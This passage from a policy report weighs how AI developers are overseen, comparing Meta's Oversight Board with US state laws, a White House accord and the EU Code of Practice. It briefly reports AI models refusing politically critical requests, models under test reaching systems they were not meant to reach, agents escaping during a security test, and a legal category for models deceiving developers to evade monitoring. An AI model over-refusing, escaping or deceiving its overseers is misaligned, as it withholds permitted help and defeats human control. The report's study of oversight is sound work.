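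In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on experience at the Board to assess what effective oversight of advanced AI would require. The article appeared on September 15, three days after Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. On October 1, the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), its main demands are that overseers come from varied backgrounds, do not work in isolation, and are independent of the companies they oversee.

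These members are recommending their own model, and the Board stands to gain if AI companies adopt it. The Board has long wanted to work with other companies. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, Meta had declined to agree to this as of April 2026, at a time of "dwindling investment" in the Board. Engadget noted that another client would improve the Board's credibility and could bring in new money. In its five-year report, the Board acknowledged that no other social media company had followed Meta's example.

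Their advice on funding and terms of office is still sound and would have helped the boards at Google and DeepMind, but the omissions matter more. The minimum list does not require the company to give reviewers access to its systems, records or staff. Yet the Board admits in its five-year report that it relies on Meta for information and never gets as much access as it would like. The list also does not call for technical expertise, so a diverse group with secure funding could still approve a badly designed virology test if nobody in it knew how to check one.

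The requirement for outside standards is also hard to meet. The Board can apply international human rights law, which governments spent decades developing. No comparable body of law defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many tests a company must run before concluding that a model would not sabotage the company's work.

An article in Just Security instead proposes several kinds of watchdog, including independent boards, campaign groups, university laboratories and councils of users. Having several would reduce the damage if one failed, though each would need its own access.

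### Why posts are easier to judge than safety tests

Yoshino told Lawfare that the Board's work resembles judicial review, in which a court checks whether officials have followed the law. Meta's published rules take the place of statutes. The comparison works because disputes about posts are mostly public, recurring and individually small, which makes them suitable for something like a court.

Anyone could read the Iranian slogan, look up Meta's rule on threats and judge whether the Board was right. In a dispute about a safety evaluation, the evidence may include confidential transcripts, training records and instructions that would help a terrorist. Outsiders have to take much more on trust, so a well-argued published decision is weaker evidence that the reviewers were right.

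The same slogan also appeared in many posts, so one ruling could guide decisions on all of them, and the Board could then count how many more people were able to use the slogan. Safety reviewers see only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last. A decision about one model may not be much of a precedent for the next, especially if the company has changed its tests. Reviewers also cannot easily measure their own success, because if no disaster follows a release, either the safeguards worked or the model could have been fairly safe without them.

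A wrong decision about a single post usually does limited harm. If Meta's Oversight Board restores a video by mistake, Meta can take it down again later, although some posts do put people in danger. Delaying an AI model could cost its developer a great deal of money, and releasing a dangerous one could do irreversible harm. A company's record of obeying hundreds of rulings that cost it little therefore doesn't show that it would accept a costly delay.

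The Board's pace would also be a problem at companies that release new models every few weeks. Its decisions can take months, and even expedited cases can take up to 30 days.

Some questions about AI do resemble the Board's usual work. In July 2026 it published a study of 10 commercial models from six providers. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the study as part of an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. The models refused an average of 34% of politically critical requests about places that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). A study like this needs no company's permission, because anyone can send political requests to a chatbot and count the refusals.

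An AI company could sensibly ask a board of this kind to decide what its chatbot should refuse to discuss. But people with technical skills and deep access to the model should judge whether it can help make a weapon or would hide its intentions from its developer.

### Signs that a board is failing

Google ended its council with a public announcement, but a board can lose its influence long before the company closes it. The clearest warning sign is that members learn about important decisions too late to affect them, as happened at Axon in 2022 and Meta in 2025. An outsider can ask a review body to list the company's last five major safety decisions and when it heard about each. A company's refusal to let the body answer is also informative.

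Another warning sign is that the board's survival depends on management's goodwill. Even an irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. The Oversight Board said in its five-year report that it had funding up to 2027. Meta later added enough to cover 2028, as Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. The Board can therefore plan about two years ahead before it needs Meta to pay again. That is much safer than a yearly budget, but members who want the Board to continue still have a reason to stay on good terms with Meta as the money runs down.

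In the Trump case, the Board put 46 questions to Facebook, which declined to answer seven, including some about how the design of its news feed had affected the spread of Trump's posts. The Board published the number of refusals with its decision. AI evaluators could do the same in every report, since refusals are easy to count, but the subjects of the unanswered questions matter more than the total.

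A shrinking remit can be harder to spot. Axon's replacement council covers fewer products than the old board did. The remit of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI also shrank, if Apollo's account of that dispute is right. Meta's Board has formally gained subjects, including posts on Threads and a trial in 2026 of reviewing decisions about users' accounts. But a board's remit can grow while the company makes its most important decisions outside it, so it is better to compare the remit with what the company is deciding that year.

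A board can show these signs and still be useful. Meta's Board has learned of major changes after they happened, it depends on Meta for its next payment, and Meta has refused to answer some of its questions, yet it still gets posts restored and rules changed. Members who see such signs should first try to renegotiate their terms, because they can resign only once. Their threat to resign would carry more weight if they published in advance which breaches would make them leave, such as the company announcing a major change without consulting them.

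## What laws and public commitments require

Meta's Oversight Board exists because Meta agreed to it, and most bodies that review AI developers also depend on the company's agreement. A law can impose a duty that the company cannot cancel. By December 2026, several governments had passed laws on the safety of the most capable models, but only Illinois had required annual outside audits, starting in 2028.

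| Rule | Who must act | What outsiders check | Who picks them | Who reads the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's internal controls work | The company | A committee of its directors | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Nothing; the company must only report how far it used outside evaluators | The company, if it uses any | The public, through the company's own summary | $1 million per violation |
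| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same group | Nothing, as in California | The company, if it uses any | The public, through the company's own summary | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The same group | Whether the company obeyed the law and its own safety framework | The company | The public and the state, both with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
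| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | How dangerous the model is, with two exceptions | The company | The European Commission; the public may get a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The company picks the checker in every row.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had got into systems they were not supposed to reach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to set up:

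1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
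4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies use a similar arrangement. The fourth layer matters most for a review body because it gives an outside auditor's findings to people who can overrule management. But the four layers do not include publishing those findings or giving them to the government.

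The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

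Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

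The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on December 3. They agreed that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about directors is weaker, as a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet by the same date.

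A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no set date for finishing any work. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working and may have to do very little. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have more to do.

The Federal Trade Commission might be able to give the promises some legal force. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has sued companies that broke their published privacy policies. A signatory that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a similar case. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, and the administration has made clear that it prefers self-policing.

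#### Who counts as independent

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for requiring an "independent" auditor without defining the word (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai points out that the accord also doesn't specify what qualifications the auditor needs or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One company might even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review.

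Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from the accreditation that Desai, its chief executive, recommends "where appropriate". The criticism is still correct, because Anthropic's contract with Accenture, a major business partner, would probably satisfy the accord as written. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could start by adopting an existing definition such as the one in AEF-1.

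### California and New York

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that had trained such a model but had no revenue would have only lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

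The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, internal use of models and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company can apparently meet this last requirement by reporting that it involved no third-party evaluators.

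According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53's most important change was to make developers' voluntary safety policies enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish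 its justification three weeks later.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" mostly means one that involves death, injury or a realised catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. One category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify is debatable, because the agents escaped during a cybersecurity test, but nobody had designed the test to make them escape.

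New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's model closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could in time build the expertise that an attorney general's staff lacks. As in California, advocates asked for outside audits and did not get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

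### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Starting in 2028, the act requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit requirement. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers moved the start back from 2027, and amended the rules on auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit partly to meet concerns raised by Anthropic.

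The act sets rules on the auditor's independence and expertise:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models.
- The report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

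The act does not define "financial interest", so shares would surely count, but a large consulting contract might not. The developer can choose a new auditor every year, so it can drop one it found too strict. The act also sets no cooling-off period, so an auditor's staff can take a job with the developer the month after an audit.

#### What the auditor checks

This review mainly assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, so a company with a lenient threshold for biological weapons could pass every year.

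Auditors might be able to go beyond the paperwork, because the same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an audit of the section should cover those statements too. Auditors would have a right to the unredacted text, so they could compare a company's public and internal accounts, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, and ask whether the public wording misled anyone. Developers would have a strong defence, because the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Auditors may also decide that such questions are too contentious and check only the paperwork.

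The act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. It does not specifically mention using the models or interviewing staff, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. The developer may also make auditors read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes, which would make a long technical review very difficult. The act does not set a level of assurance. Auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession has not yet settled what those are for AI.

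Employees who help an auditor may lack legal protection from retaliation. Illinois and California both protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but neither state includes outside auditors or evaluators among those recipients. Other whistleblower laws might help, but an employee should not need a lawyer to find out whether it is safe to answer an auditor's question. After the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR, adding auditors to the protected recipients would be an obvious amendment.

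#### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and should describe what kind of material it cut and why. Even if the state asks for more, the act entitles it only to a redacted report. This limit is strange, since letting a few cleared officials read the whole text would do the company little harm. Another clause exempts unredacted audits "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

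A developer can still release or use a model after a critical audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have an audit. For a company just at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to commission one. The embarrassment of being the only company without an audit is probably a stronger incentive.

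Illinois's audit duty may spread beyond the state. A developer can satisfy the act by complying with a federal rule instead, if that rule also requires independent audits and is at least substantially equivalent. The White House Accord would not qualify because it imposes no requirements. Congress could also override the state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal system that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Whether such a law included the Illinois audit would matter more to reviewers than almost any other detail.

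### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties and the most detailed expectations about outside evaluation. It gives developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure.

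The EU AI Act does not say in detail how developers should meet its requirements. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. Signing is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the act by following the Code, and one that does not sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

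Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators assess each model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The company chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the subject, experience of testing models and good information security. The Code suggests that about 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, whereas Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

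A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases.

**The new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.** The earlier model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new one should do no better on relevant tests of dangerous abilities and have no new features that add to the risk. This spares a company from repeating the assessment for a slightly smaller or cheaper version. But the comparison relies on the company's own tests, so if they miss an improvement in dangerous abilities, nobody outside the company will have a chance to find it.

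**The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** To use this exception, the company must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, the exception could apply often. A company could also make it more likely to apply by offering poor terms, such as inadequate access, that evaluators turn down. The Commission should ask to see the rejected offers as well as the public call.

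After release, signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access for research and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. A review body that the company did not pick for its official evaluation might use this access to run its own tests.

The company sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. If no outsider took part, the company has to explain why. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

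The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand access for them and, if necessary, make the company restrict or withdraw the model. None of the American laws provides for a regulator to choose the reviewer.

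### Government testing in the United States

The US government tests some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that let the center examine models before release. These agreements are voluntary and do not require the center's approval for a release.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, set out a more formal process, though only for models with advanced cyber abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain how it is supposed to work:

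1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests and decide what level of cyber ability should bring a model into the scheme.
2. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models have reached that level.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer then releases it first to "trusted partners", selected together with the government.

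The scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the government gained no authority to block a launch. Levi and colleagues note that companies that stay out could still be at a disadvantage, for instance when they bid for government contracts.

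The order gave officials 60 days to write the details. On August 4 they reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but the White House said it had no plans to publish the draft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

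There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and hostile governments could learn what American agencies fear. That case does not extend to the rest of the framework, because the government could publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long reviews take and what it does after a bad result without revealing the questions. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a company took part or whether its model did badly.

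#### A release that the government did stop

The government intervened that same month despite the lack of formal authority. In June 2026 it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which, in Forlini's words, "effectively took" them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot block a release, but other parts of the government can come close to blocking one by using laws written for other purposes. Companies know this, which probably makes them more willing to cooperate with voluntary testing. But using these laws for oversight has serious faults. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and were not designed for judging safety evaluations. Without a published standard, developers cannot know beforehand what would satisfy officials,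 and the public cannot judge whether officials treat rival companies alike.

### A warning from New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software.

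For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit summaries and notices to candidates. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city interpreted narrowly to mean that the software's output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such software, that it considers itself exempt or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance"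 because an outsider cannot tell which of these is true.

Enforcement was weak too. The city relied largely on complaints, but a job applicant who has never heard of the software is unlikely to complain about it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

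Illinois has avoided the worst of this. Large AI developers must file a statement with the state every year from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Anyone can then check which developers on the list have no published audit. Coverage also depends on revenue and computing power, which are harder to dispute than how much a recruiter relies on a score. A company could still fail to file, but so few developers are this large that someone would notice.

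The European Code is more vulnerable because a company can decide for itself that a new model is "similarly safe" and needs no outside evaluation. The company must justify this decision to the AI Office, which makes the Code better than New York City's rule, but the public may never see the justification. The Commission could fix this by publishing a list of models, each marked "evaluated by outsiders", "exempt as similarly safe" or "no evaluator found".

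Another weakness of New York City's Local Law 144 is that it makes an employer whose audit reveals serious bias publish the figures, but does not require it to stop using the software. This gives employers a reason to avoid the audit and little reason to act on its findings. Illinois has copied this weakness in part. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for having a framework that its auditor considers dangerously weak.

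### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised an AI developer under any of these safety laws, partly because the laws are new. New York's duties and most of Illinois's have not taken effect, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, though California's law has been in force for nearly a year.

California's SB 53 had an early test case in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently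 for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied.

The attorney general has not publicly taken a side. The dispute shows how hard it will be to enforce a framework that the company wrote itself, because a company accused of breaking an unclear promise can usually interpret the promise in a way that means it complied. Homewood and colleagues advise rewriting each commitment as a specific control, which would help prosecutors as much as reviewers. But companies have a new reason to keep their promises vague, because breaking them can now cost money.

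Governments have had more effect on AI developers through older laws than through new safety laws. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to protect the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, and federal officials used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models. They had leverage because OpenAI needed consent to restructure and Anthropic needed permission to sell. Under the new safety laws, an American attorney general will have to find a violation, prove it and ask a court for a fine that the company can easily afford.

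The Illinois audits could make the first two steps much easier, since each report has to describe any material deviations from the company's framework. A prosecutor would start with a signed list of breaches instead of a watchdog's reading of public documents. But developers choose their auditors, and knowing how the reports could be used may lead them to prefer lenient ones. Auditors who hope to be hired again may also have a reason to be lenient.
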